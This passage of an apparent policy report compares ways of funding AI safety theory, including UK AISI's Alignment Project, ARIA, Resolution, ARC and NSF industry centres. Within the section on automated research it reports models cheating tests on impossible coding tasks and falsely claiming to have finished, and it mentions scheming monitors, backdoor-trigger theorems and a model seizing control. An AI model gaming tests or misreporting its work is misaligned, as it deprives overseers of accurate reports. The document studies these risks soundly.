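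OpenAI addresses this kind of worry by saying that its money does not influence selection and only allows the fund to support more projects that reviewers have already approved. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that also backs the fund, helps administer the grant.

The order of events supports OpenAI's account. UK AISI had published its research agenda and received the full proposals by October 2025. OpenAI announced its contribution in February 2026, when the fund already had a large pool of reviewed proposals, so OpenAI could hardly have influenced what researchers proposed in that round. OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 projects at the average grant size.

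This argument does not apply to Anthropic or AWS, which backed the fund from the beginning, or to OpenAI in any later round. The 2025 guidance allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. A funder may choose not to do so, as OpenAI's statement implies, but future applicants would want to know whether funders still have this right and which of them have used it.

The advisory board also has company ties. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and another adviser, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Bengio's LawZero won one of the 60 grants. These connections don't prove favouritism. The advisers' stated role is to guide the fund's direction, a separate panel assesses the proposals, and UK AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest during the reviews. But UK AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so an applicant who lost to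 a project with such connections could not check how well these safeguards worked.

### The second round

In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that a second round would open that summer, and in March the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected the same. By 13 August, AISI had written on the fund's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and the departure of alignment staff to found Resolution that year is not evidence of one.

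In October 2026, the government announced a further £120 million for UK AISI as part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). The £120 million is for the institute as a whole, so it does not show whether theorists will get another round of funding.

UK AISI also has smaller grant schemes. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, open since March 2025, that offers up to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security. The fund's main topics, such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI, are further from theory.

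If a grant ends after a missed funding round, professors keep their posts, but the postdoctoral researchers they hired with it may have to leave. A mathematician who spent a year learning about alignment may return to other problems because the next available grant is in another field.

### Two other designs

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, has its own fund, the AI Safety Fund. Companies provide most of the money. In one round, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, or roughly $450,000 each, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Apollo Research, for example, received a grant to build monitors that look for signs of scheming in an AI agent without having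 access to the agent's inner workings.

Narrow calls like these help a funder get answers to questions it already has. They are less suitable for theory, where researchers often have to find the right question first. A complexity theorist with a new idea about oversight would have had trouble fitting it into any of the four topics.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI is a state programme with £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. Much of the work is mathematical, and the teams work on parts of one plan, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes. They are defining formal languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write a model of some part of the world, a specification of what must not go wrong there, a controller that acts in it, and a proof certificate. The certificate is an argument that the controller meets the specification in the modelled world, and a computer can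 check it quickly.

A supermartingale certificate can, for example, put an upper limit on the probability that a chemical reactor will overheat under a given controller. It assigns each state of the reactor a number V that is never negative. V must be at least 1 in every overheated state, and from any state its average value after the next step must not be higher than its current value. The probability of ever overheating is then no greater than V at the start. If V starts at 0.001, the risk is at most one in a thousand, however long the reactor runs. The checker only has to confirm the conditions on V, without simulating years of operation. A team at the University of Birmingham is working on certificates of this type for more complex requirements.

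The guarantee holds for the modelled reactor. If the real reactor can do something the model leaves out, such as leak, the proof does not cover it. ARIA therefore wants models that include every behaviour that could occur, even if they also include some that could not.

ARIA lists at least 18 theory teams, drawn from universities such as Oxford, Edinburgh and Pisa, small organisations, and independent researchers. It marks at least seven as closed, including one on learning-theoretic AI safety led by Vanessa Kosoy, though this may only mean that their contracts have ended. The programme now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, and its open funding call is for cybersecurity. ARIA also planned a dedicated research organisation, but neither of the programme's two current parts, tooling and applications, is one. It is unclear whether ARIA dropped the plan or changed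 its form.

| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Over £27 million | More than $5 million in one round | £59 million |
| Who pays? | Governments, philanthropies and companies | Mostly AI companies | The British state |
| Who chooses the problems? | UK AISI sets broad areas, researchers propose projects | The fund issues calls on narrow topics | ARIA sets a common technical plan |
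| Place of theory | One accepted kind of work | No call of its own in that round | A dedicated group of mathematical teams |

ARIA's plan gives theorists a reason to make their results fit together that they would not have in 60 separate projects, but it also ties them to one idea of how to make AI safe. Van Roy's model of misalignment or the work on memory design would have had no obvious place in the plan. Since researchers do not yet know which approach will work, the Alignment Project's looser design seems the better choice, provided the funding continues.

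### Cash, computing power and model credits

Much of the newest support for AI safety research in Britain is computing power rather than cash. On 15 October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced $250 million in computing power, at $50 million a year for five years. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reported that researchers will get access through Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain. The beneficiaries include Imperial College London and a research lab that Imperial, Oxford and University College London founded together. At the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement, one year of the pledge is nominally worth about £37 million, more than the whole Alignment Project.

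Nine days later, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will contribute £100 million. Stan reports that OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, plus model access, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The lab shows that a joint body can depend on companies for up to two thirds of its announced resources without receiving any cash from them, though its work is unrelated to safety theory.

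In-kind contributions like these meet only some of theorists' needs. Model credits could pay for work such as Resolution's translation of a theorem into Lean, and computing power lets a theorist check whether a guarantee about training holds in a real network. But a university can't pay a postdoctoral researcher in credits. The £5 million in AWS credits, shared equally among 60 projects, would come to about £83,000 each, which a group working only with pen and paper might never use.

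A donor of credits keeps more control than a donor of cash. A university that receives cash for a project can hire whomever it needs and buy computing power from any supplier, but it can spend credits only on what the donor or its partners sell. The donor usually sets the price too, so it can determine how much research a pledge buys. If a company doubles the price of using a model, £1 million in credits pays for half as many experiments. The pledge may also cost the company far less than its stated value, because the list price includes a profit and some of the machines might otherwise stand idle.

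Depending on the contract, a donor that provides access to its models can also decide which versions researchers may use, forbid certain kinds of experiment and retire a model before anyone has repeated a result. It may be able to see what researchers ask the models, which could discourage a team looking for flaws in the donor's own safety methods. A fund can reduce these problems by negotiating fixed prices, guaranteed access for the length of a project and limits on what the donor may record. It can also collect credits from several companies, so that no team depends on a single supplier.

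Cash also comes with conditions. The Alignment Project, for example, pays monthly in arrears. But a company that has already paid its share into a fund cannot stop one project whose findings it dislikes, whereas a company that supplies the models might be able to close the project's account. If that happened to the Biosecurity Lab, it could at least keep its staff, because it has public money for salaries.

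## How does an independent institute for safety theorists work?

An independent institute employs theorists directly, so they can stay on a problem for longer than a two-year grant allows. Resolution, which started in June 2026 under the name Sequent, is trying to do this on a scale new to alignment theory. Its founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. According to a notice in *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it had nearly 30 within a couple of months. Its main office is in Berkeley, California, and some researchers work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

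### Two research groups with one employer

Three of Resolution's seven founders, Geoffrey Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, came from UK AISI's alignment team. The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, which has since merged with Resolution.

Timaeus started small. In 2023 it had a grant of $142,000, and another nonprofit, Ashgro, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering money on its behalf. Its researchers collaborated mainly through online seminars and a chat server, and they planned a course on mathematical methods in AI safety at the University of Melbourne. Murfet gave up tenure in pure mathematics to work on Timaeus's research.

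That research applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. Many different settings of a neural network's numbers produce the same behaviour, and Watanabe worked out what this means for learning. His results concern a Bayesian learner, which considers all possible settings at once and weighs each by how well it explains n examples. Such a learner prefers the family of solutions with the lowest value of F, where roughly

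F = nL + λ log n

Here L is the average error per example, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solutions are. Suppose solution A has an average error 0.01 higher than solution B's, but a learning coefficient 10 lower. With few examples, the learner settles on A because it is simpler. At about 9,100 examples, A's extra error begins to outweigh its simplicity, and the learner switches to B. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition. If real networks learn in this way, developers could look for the moments when a network acquires a new ability or behaviour. Timaeus acknowledged in 2023 that nobody knew how common these transitions were in neural networks. Ordinary training also differs from the ideal Bayesian learning that the formula describes.

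Resolution uses this theory to explain why the two groups joined. Learning theory might reveal the "knobs" of training, the moments when an intervention changes a model's behaviour most, but it cannot determine what that behaviour should be. Scalable oversight might do that. For example, debate could provide a reward for honest answers, and developers could use learning theory to apply it just before a network settles into a habit of bluffing. Learning theorists might also predict which heuristics, or rules of thumb, a model will pick up. Oversight researchers need to know this for their methods to keep working on stronger systems.

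This is a plausible research plan, but it does not show that the groups needed to merge, since they had already worked together while they had separate employers. The founders' case for merging is that people in the same building talk more often and notice connections they would otherwise miss.

### The grant

Resolution's first funding comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The grant has a base of $108 million, and a further $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the institute needs. The full $160 million (about £120 million) is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project and about thirteen times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, although Resolution will presumably spend it over several years.

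Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution. The Alignment Project announced its winners about five months after its application deadline. A single funder can move faster because it does not have to run an open competition or satisfy several backers.

Much of the money will go on salaries. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advert from September 2026, lists five pay levels in Berkeley, from $236,000 to $930,000 a year. Sixty researchers at the second level, $346,000, would cost about $21 million a year, so the base grant could cover their salaries for roughly five years if Resolution spent it on nothing else. The founders acknowledge that they pay well above the norm for universities and nonprofits, though they cannot match the company shares that industry labs give their staff.

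Resolution has only one funder, Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving loses interest, everyone at the institute, including the senior researchers, could lose their job at the same time. The conditions on the $52 million also give managers a reason to hire quickly, even when the right person is hard to find.

The founders want to raise money from more sources once they have shown that their approach works. They expect donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. This would make Resolution less dependent on Coefficient Giving. But the new donors' wealth would come from the companies whose safety methods Resolution intends to criticise, so the institute could end up with several funders who share an interest in those companies.

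Resolution's base grant also includes a small budget for grants to other organisations. The founders plan to support good alignment research elsewhere and resources that the whole field uses. This would make Resolution a small shared fund as well as an institute, and it would sometimes have to judge applications from groups that compete with it for staff.

### Research directors with their own teams

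A large institute risks putting everyone behind one idea. Resolution tries to avoid this with a federated structure. A handful of research directors, who all report to Irving, have substantial autonomy over their teams' direction, culture and hiring. The first research areas include learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and personas (the clusters of related traits that a model shows in its behaviour).

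The agent foundations team is an early sign of how much freedom the directors have. Its five members, Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, continue a line of research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit in Berkeley. One of their starting points is that standard theories of decision-making place the agent outside the world it reasons about. A real agent is only one part of its world, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world, which includes itself. The team wants a theory of minds that applies to such agents, and its current projects concern concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory.

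Their views differ from the founders' in important ways. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen wrote that this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying or stopping the race towards it is generally a higher priority than technical safety research. He was unsure how much AI would speed up the team's work. He also said that joining did not mean endorsing everything else at Resolution. The new team has some independence, since it can publish such reservations.

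That independence will be harder to maintain over money and computing power, because a director who controls hiring and research topics still depends on whoever divides the computing budget. The institute seems to be working out how to divide it. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, a mentor's profile from a training programme for safety researchers, lists improving the compute allocation system as a possible trainee project.

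Irving has argued against ever moving all resources to one favoured approach. In an interview that Reed (2026) recorded on 29 June for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with its own podcast, he gave three reasons:

- Each extra dollar spent on AI-assisted research in one area usually brings less than the dollar before, so it pays to keep the other areas going.
- Researchers will probably still disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive a week before somebody trains it, so nobody will know when the time has come to concentrate.
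- People do better work if they know that the institute will not suddenly drop their team.

These are good reasons, but they are only intentions, which a future head of Resolution could abandon. Because the directors report to one person, the diversity of the research depends heavily on that person's judgement.

### Why the founders stayed outside the industry labs

Joining an AI company would have given the founders access to its models and security, and let them see how it trains its systems. They stayed independent partly because they "might need to yell". If they find only obstacles to alignment, they believe they can say so more loudly from outside.

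Irving later described this as a constant task rather than a last resort. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles as they appear and to celebrate them as much as positive results. Complexity theorists already do this. One of their best-known results, the relativisation barrier, concerns whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. It rules out any proof that would still work if all computers could consult the same black box, so researchers could stop looking for proofs of that kind. A theorem showing that a popular safety method must fail under certain conditions could be just as useful, and could also support a case for slowing AI development.

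Irving's other concern is that the labs do hardly any theory. He attributes this to decades in which machine learning researchers made progress by running experiments. He thinks they might be right that experiments will keep working, but their evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. He expects the problem to change once models exceed human ability, and he thinks researchers should use mathematical models to study that situation in advance.

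Resolution's default is to publish openly and quickly, subject to a dual-use review. It has no product to protect, so it should have fewer reasons than a company to hold papers back. How open it is in practice will depend on who conducts the reviews and how often they stop a paper.

### The shortage of experienced people

Resolution needs people who can lead research, and there are few of them. At UK AISI, Irving found that talented junior researchers were much easier to hire than senior ones. High salaries may bring some mathematicians and physicists into the field, but will also attract people who already work on alignment elsewhere. Hiring those people makes Resolution larger without adding to the number of safety theorists.

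The founders concede this, and also that their approach disadvantages younger researchers. At the launch, they did not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. They recognise that healthy sciences usually depend on strong contact between generations, and that new ideas become more valuable if AI systems can do more of the routine work. Doctoral candidates also lose a supervisor when a professor leaves a university for an institute without students.

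Gillen's team plans to hire interns and junior researchers after recruiting more experienced people. Holness-Tofts mentors trainees, who might help launch or revise a Fellows programme. These plans are small compared with a target of 40 to 80 staff. Resolution has announced nothing comparable to a doctoral programme, which gives students several years to learn how to choose problems.

### The bet on automated research

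The founders expect most of Resolution's impact to come from AI systems doing a growing share of the research. They think theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a formal proof. Developers can reward a model for correct proofs during training, and researchers can discard wrong ones without reading them. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they accept that their proofs will be about simplified models and that experiments will still add information.

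Irving imagines theorists spending their time on definitions while AI systems generate conjectures, prove or refute them and run numerical tests. He would like, for example, a simple mathematical model of how companies now train AI, in which a network first learns from human text and then repeatedly learns from text it produces itself. A good model would reproduce some strange effects seen in experiments. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to favour owls and had it produce lists of numbers, and a second network trained on those numbers also came to favour owls. If theorists could explain such effects, they could ask which training methods preserve good traits.

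Speed matters to this plan because Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years, although he allows that it could take ten or twenty. Nobody knows whether alignment needs decades of deep mathematics or mainly better definitions. If it needs the mathematics, Irving thinks the work will come too late. If it mainly needs better definitions, he believes a good team could make progress in six months or a year.

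AI systems achieved a good deal in mathematics in 2026. The founders' main example is the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and an AI system helped show that he was wrong. People had developed the method interactively and then let it run by itself on a large set of well-defined problems.

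In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many come with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians still need to check them. If one mathematician spent a week on each manuscript, all 722 would take about 14 years.

A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI system. Erdős also stated his conjecture precisely long before any AI system worked on it, whereas many alignment questions still lack an agreed definition. Choosing assumptions and definitions takes judgement, and the founders admit that AI systems have much less of it than the best human researchers. The founders plan to start with ordinary tools, such as coding assistants and software that uses one company's model to check the work of another's.

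### How automated research could mislead

While at UK AISI, Irving and Pfau helped to write one of the most detailed criticisms of this bet, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to establish that the next one is safe. It argues that even if the systems are not scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing hidden goals), the research could look convincing and be badly wrong.

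Proving a theorem is a crisp task because experts agree on what counts as success, while judging what an experiment implies about a future model is a fuzzy one. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but on others human judgement is systematically wrong. If developers use those judgements to train AI systems to do research, the systems learn to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

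Some of the resulting mistakes may be unlike any a person would make. In one of the paper's examples, an AI doing research stores a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can tell from the name what it is being tested for. Models from the spring of 2026 also misreported their work. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. In 29% of samples from similar tests by OpenAI, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

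Papers could each be correct and still lead to a wrong conclusion when somebody combines them. Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption about how models behave, which has a 20% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the papers would look equally reassuring whether or not the system was scheming. The probability is then about 17%. AI researchers with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more papers than people can compare.

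In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment research it may come too late. Irving imagines that capability research and alignment research each fail 20% of the time at the level of superintelligence. A company whose capability research fails gets a weak model, notices and tries again, but if its alignment research fails, the model may take control before anybody can correct the mistake.

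The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that companies hoping to automate capability research or other valuable work will also struggle to evaluate what AI systems produce, so they are likely to put a lot of effort into solving the problem. That effort may help with errors that make products worse, but it will help less with the errors Irving is worried about, which appear only in systems stronger than any that exist.

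Theory escapes part of this criticism because proofs have a clear standard of correctness. For example, a computer check could have caught the mistake in the 2025 debate theorem before its release. But it could not have shown whether stability is a sensible condition to place on human arguments, or whether real training satisfies the theorem's other assumptions. A safety assessment would depend on those judgements, which have no such clear standard.

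Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI systems for such judgements. Developers could train them on easier tasks and learn to predict how the skill carries over to harder ones, or they could use scalable oversight to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Existing oversight methods do not handle pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses. Resolution is researching both approaches, so it would need some of the results it hopes to get by automation before it could fully trust its automated research. It can keep people in charge of fuzzy judgements at first, but this would slow progress.

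The same tools might also help companies build more powerful AI. Gillen worried about this before he joined. His best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of existing models and avoid research that improves AI in general. Timaeus acknowledged a similar risk in 2023, that a better understanding of how networks learn could help people train stronger ones.

### Why automation makes theorists depend on the labs

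Mathematicians who rely on a frontier model for conjectures and proofs need an industry lab's permission to work, at least when the best model is not on sale. The founders expect labs to keep some of their strongest models from general release for long periods. This has already happened with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which theorists elsewhere could read without being able to use the model that produced them for alignment research.

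For released models, the main obstacle is cost. Resolution's translation of a known theorem into Lean cost an estimated $135,000. The whole conditional $52 million would pay for about 385 projects of that size. Work on this scale is far beyond a university group's budget, which is why the founders treat fundraising and automation as one problem.

Access to unreleased models takes more than money. A lab will want to be sure that nobody can steal or misuse a model through an outside institute, so Resolution would need secure computers, rules about who may use them and specialist staff. A group of five could hardly afford all this, which is one reason the founders wanted a large organisation. The founders warn that even with these measures, a lab might not be the only party that decides who gets access, which presumably means that governments could have a say.

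Security requirements could also make Resolution less open. The founders hope to share their automation tools with other alignment organisations, but they do not yet know how this would fit with the protections labs may demand. If those protections prevented sharing, smaller groups might read about methods they cannot use.

The dependence also weakens one of the founders' reasons for staying outside the labs, which is to be free to announce that a company's safety method fails. That company could respond by ending Resolution's early access to new models. Even without a threat, researchers might soften their criticism to avoid losing that access.

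Some work would continue even if theorists lost all access. People can still write definitions and proofs by hand, and openly available models are good enough for many experiments. Irving points out that several important studies of personas used small models of this kind. AISI researchers, for example, used them to study how training that lets a model cheat for rewards may also make it worse in other ways. But if AI systems become much better at mathematics than people, theorists without the best models could fall behind the companies whose methods they are trying to assess.

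### Three other institutes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Simplex and LawZero also have their own research staff, but each has a narrower programme than Resolution.

ARC wants to design training methods that reward AI systems for honestly reporting what they believe. It has mostly pursued this through heuristic arguments about how networks behave. ARC describes this approach as combining mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do, with formal verification, which proves that a system meets a specification. Its researchers have also published theorems. One paper considers an attacker who changes a function on a randomly chosen trigger input, and a defender who has to recognise the trigger when it appears. The paper proves that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. Under cryptographic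 assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the much larger class of functions that circuits of polynomial size can compute.

ARC is growing too. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director expected rapid growth over the following few months and planned to spend six months mainly on ARC's core agenda. ARC's work is more narrowly focused than Resolution's. Because its researchers share one goal, they may reach it sooner if the agenda succeeds, but ARC has fewer alternatives if it fails.

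ARC exchanges ideas with people it doesn't employ. It credits visitors and outside collaborators with some of its research, thanks Irving for comments on one post, and has drawn attention to a former researcher's essays about the obstacles its programme faces. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument for one large institute, since small institutes already exchange useful criticism, though it doesn't show that they do so often enough.

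Simplex is closer to Timaeus. Its founders, the neuroscientist Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers, use computational mechanics, the mathematics of what a system must remember about the past to predict the future. In 2024, they and their colleagues trained small networks to predict sequences from a source with hidden states. They found that the networks' internal activity reflected the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states, arranged in the geometry the theory predicts. Computational mechanics is one of the areas Resolution wants to support or share with other organisations.

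LawZero has the closest ties to a university, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is a professor at the Université de Montréal. Its central idea is a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but does not pursue goals of its own. Much of its work is building this system, so it needs engineers and computing power as well as theorists.

The three also differ in who could influence them. ARC received an early grant of $265,000 from Open Philanthropy, so it and Resolution have both relied on the same philanthropic funder. LawZero's next phase depends mainly on the Canadian and German governments. They are less likely to lose interest at the same time as a private donor, but their priorities may change after an election. Personal ties also matter. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI's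 new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*. He said that the appointment neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

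## How do research centres and consortia with company members work?

A university can also pool research through a member centre, in which companies pay for a say in what professors and their students study. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme of Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers is a useful model because its centres all follow published rules. The programme has no well-known centre for AI safety theory, so judging how the rules would suit theorists takes some guesswork.

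### Fees and votes

The National Science Foundation (NSF) sets rules for these centres in its 2020 call for proposals, *Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers Program (IUCRC)*. Members can be companies, nonprofits or government agencies. They fund "pre-competitive" research, which scientists intend to publish and which companies can support together even if they are competitors. A centre at two universities needs the equivalent of at least six full members and $300,000 in cash fees in each of its first five years. The NSF adds $150,000 a year for each university to cover administration.

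At least 90% of the membership fees must go towards the direct costs of research. This limit matters because American universities add overheads to most grants to pay for buildings and administration. At a rate of 60%, which is not unusual, a $100,000 grant pays for only $62,500 of research, while the same sum in membership fees pays for at least $90,000.

Each member has one representative on the Industry Advisory Board, which ranks the proposed projects. In the National Science Foundation's own example, a centre collects $625,000 from ten organisations, and an eleventh contributes in kind. They share 9.5 votes. Six of the eleven show how the votes work:

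| Contributor | Annual fee | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | $50,000 | 1 |
| Company B | $100,000 | 2 |
| Company C | $150,000 | 2 |
| Company D | $25,000 | 0.5 |
| Company E | In-kind contribution only | 0 |
| Start-up H, linked to the centre's lead researcher | $50,000 | 0 |

Company C pays 50% more than Company B but has no more votes, because the NSF caps every member at two. The NSF also forbids any voting method that would let one company alone fund its favourite project, since that would amount to contract research. An AI company that gave only computing time or model credits would, like Company E, have no formal say in the choice of projects.

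The cap gives less protection against companies that want the same thing. Companies B and C and another member with 1.5 votes hold 5.5 of the 9.5 votes. In a centre for AI safety, three industry labs with that many votes could lower the ranking of any project that might expose a weakness in the training methods they all use. Government agencies and nonprofits can counterbalance these labs only by becoming paying members.

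### One project from proposal to paper

Suppose a complexity theorist at one of the two universities wants to find out when training leads two debating AI systems to the equilibrium in which both are honest. She writes a short summary, which, according to the National Science Foundation's *IUCRC solicitation*, should ideally reach the members before their board meets. At the meeting, she has to convince company representatives, rather than other theorists, that the answer would be useful to several of the companies.

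The board then ranks her project against the others. Formally it only makes recommendations, and the professors who lead the centre are responsible for carrying out the research. In practice the members seem to decide. The National Science Foundation's *Joining a Center*, a guide for companies, describes a board that "ranks and selects" projects. If each project costs $80,000 a year, the centre in the example can afford seven, so the theorist's project needs to rank in the top seven.

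If she succeeds, a doctoral student can start work on the proof. The centre shares its results with all members, so the companies see them before the public does.

When the paper is ready, members can review it under the National Science Foundation's *Membership Agreement*, a standard contract with non-negotiable terms. The universities keep the right to publish, but a member can request a delay in writing if it gives a reason and meets a deadline. Each centre fills in the deadline and the maximum delay in its copy of the contract. An agreement on the website of SMU, a university in Texas, allows a delay of up to a year for proprietary reasons if the company asks within 60 days. An older NSF template, the *Sample agreement form*, has the same 60-day deadline.

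On SMU's terms, members have 60 days to object after the theorist sends them her draft, and an objection could hold the paper back until a year after she sent it. That is a long time in a field where Resolution's founders think superintelligence may be about three years away. But a company might struggle to justify the delay, because the usual proprietary reason is a patent application and nobody can patent a theorem, although a company might try to patent a training method based on it. The standard contract gives members no right to delete anything from the paper.

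Any inventions belong to the universities. Members can get a free, non-exclusive licence if they help pay for the patent, and they can use the centre's software without paying royalties. The NSF also offers two more open versions of the contract:

- The centre releases all its software as open source, and neither the universities nor the members patent it.
- All results enter the public domain once the project is complete and members have reviewed the publication.

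The public-domain version would suit safety theory best, because labs that never joined the centre could use the results too.

A new centre can receive NSF support for ten years, much longer than a two-year grant from the Alignment Project. After that, it has to rely on fees and other income. But members pay year by year and can leave after giving notice, so a few departures could leave a doctoral student without funding halfway through a thesis.

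In July 2026, the NSF was not accepting proposals for such centres but expected to issue a new call later in the year if funding allowed, according to a notice passed on by the University of Alabama (2026). In March, the university had held a planning meeting for its own proposed centre on AI in manufacturing and construction, where companies can expect more immediate benefits than from alignment theory.

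### How much power companies had in 1990

The best-known survey of university centres with company funding is more than 30 years old. Wesley Cohen, Richard Florida and W. Richard Goe ran it from Carnegie Mellon University and reported the results to the Ford Foundation in *University-industry research centers in the United States* (1994). Cohen, Florida and Randazzese analysed the same survey in the draft book *For Knowledge and Profit* (1996).

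The researchers contacted 437 universities that received money from industry, and 92% responded. Together these universities identified 1,466 research centres. Of these, 1,056 had at least $100,000 a year in outside funding, some of it from at least one company. The sample therefore went well beyond the NSF's own programme. Just under half of the centres, 511, answered a detailed questionnaire about 1990. Many of them had given companies considerable power:

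- 52.5% allowed companies to delay papers.
- More than a third allowed companies to have information deleted from papers, and 31.1% allowed both deletion and delay.
- 64.5% reported that companies had a moderate or strong influence on the choice of research.
- 13.4% sometimes restricted what professors in the centre could tell one another about a project, and 41.5% restricted what they could tell the public.

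These figures show what companies could do, not how often they did it. The questionnaire also did not distinguish between deleting a scientific finding and deleting something harmless, such as a product specification. More than half of the centres did not answer, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

Companies had more power in centres that they funded more heavily. Half of the centres that got most of their money from industry allowed deletion, compared with 30% of the others. Cohen and colleagues also found that centres that allowed deletion produced more commercial results, such as patents, and fewer research papers. The rule itself may not have reduced the number of papers, because the centres most focused on improving companies' products were also the most likely to allow deletion, and they would probably have written fewer papers anyway.

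Florida reported in *The Role of the University* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) that professors and university administrators were the main force behind the creation of 73% of the centres, and industry behind only 11%. The universities were the ones looking for money, which may have weakened their position when they negotiated over publication.

Research managers at companies also complained that a centre's projects had to appeal to many companies at once, so they were often too general to be of much use to any one of them. Several managers preferred to give a single professor $50,000 to $100,000 over several years, which also gave them more control. Generality is less of a problem for theorists, since a theorem about a training method is meant to be general.

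Newer evidence on company-funded research is patchy, and little of it concerns member centres. In the early 2000s, GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, asked universities and colleges about their institution-wide policies in its *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education*. Of 171 institutions, 92.4% let sponsors delay papers in some circumstances. This does not show that companies had gained power since 1990, because the question also covered government sponsors and counted even short delays. More tellingly, 14 of 160 institutions (8.8%) knew of a sponsor that had delayed a paper beyond the permitted time in the previous three years.

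In *Delay and secrecy*, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2015) used survey data on German academics and concluded that industry sponsorship puts open publication at risk, even after allowing for the possibility that academics who attract sponsors differ from the rest. *For Money or Glory?* compares surveys of experimental biologists, mathematicians and physicists over about 30 years and finds that secrecy increased, particularly among the biologists. Safety theorists work more like mathematicians, so the results from biology may overstate the danger for them.

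Working with companies does not seem to make research worse. In *Does university-industry collaboration adversely affect university research?*, Hicks and Hamilton found that about 3.3 in every 1,000 joint papers by universities and companies from the 1980s and early 1990s reached an elite category, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 from a single university. They suggested that company researchers, who are under less pressure to publish, may write up only their more important results. The comparison covers only published papers, so it can't show how much research companies held back.

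### The consortium at NIST

In February 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It had more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments. NIST housed it within the US AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up a few months earlier.

Members signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between federal laboratories and outside organisations. They could contribute expertise, data, models, computing infrastructure or meeting space. Under American law, a federal laboratory can provide staff, equipment and facilities under such an agreement but cannot pay its partners. A university theorist could therefore join the discussions, but the consortium could not pay for her time or hire a student to work with her.

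Theory was not a priority for the NIST consortium either. NIST wanted guidelines for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), testing what AI systems can do, managing risks, ensuring safety and security, and watermarking AI-generated content. It also planned to lay the foundations of a new measurement science for AI safety. That could have included some theory, such as a mathematical account of what evaluators may conclude from a test, but there is no public sign that the consortium produced any.

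The government then changed the consortium's direction. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement. The agreement no longer listed AI safety among the skills NIST wanted from them, and it added reducing "ideological bias" in AI models as a priority. In June, the Department of Commerce renamed the parent institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is unclear how much the members have done together since then.

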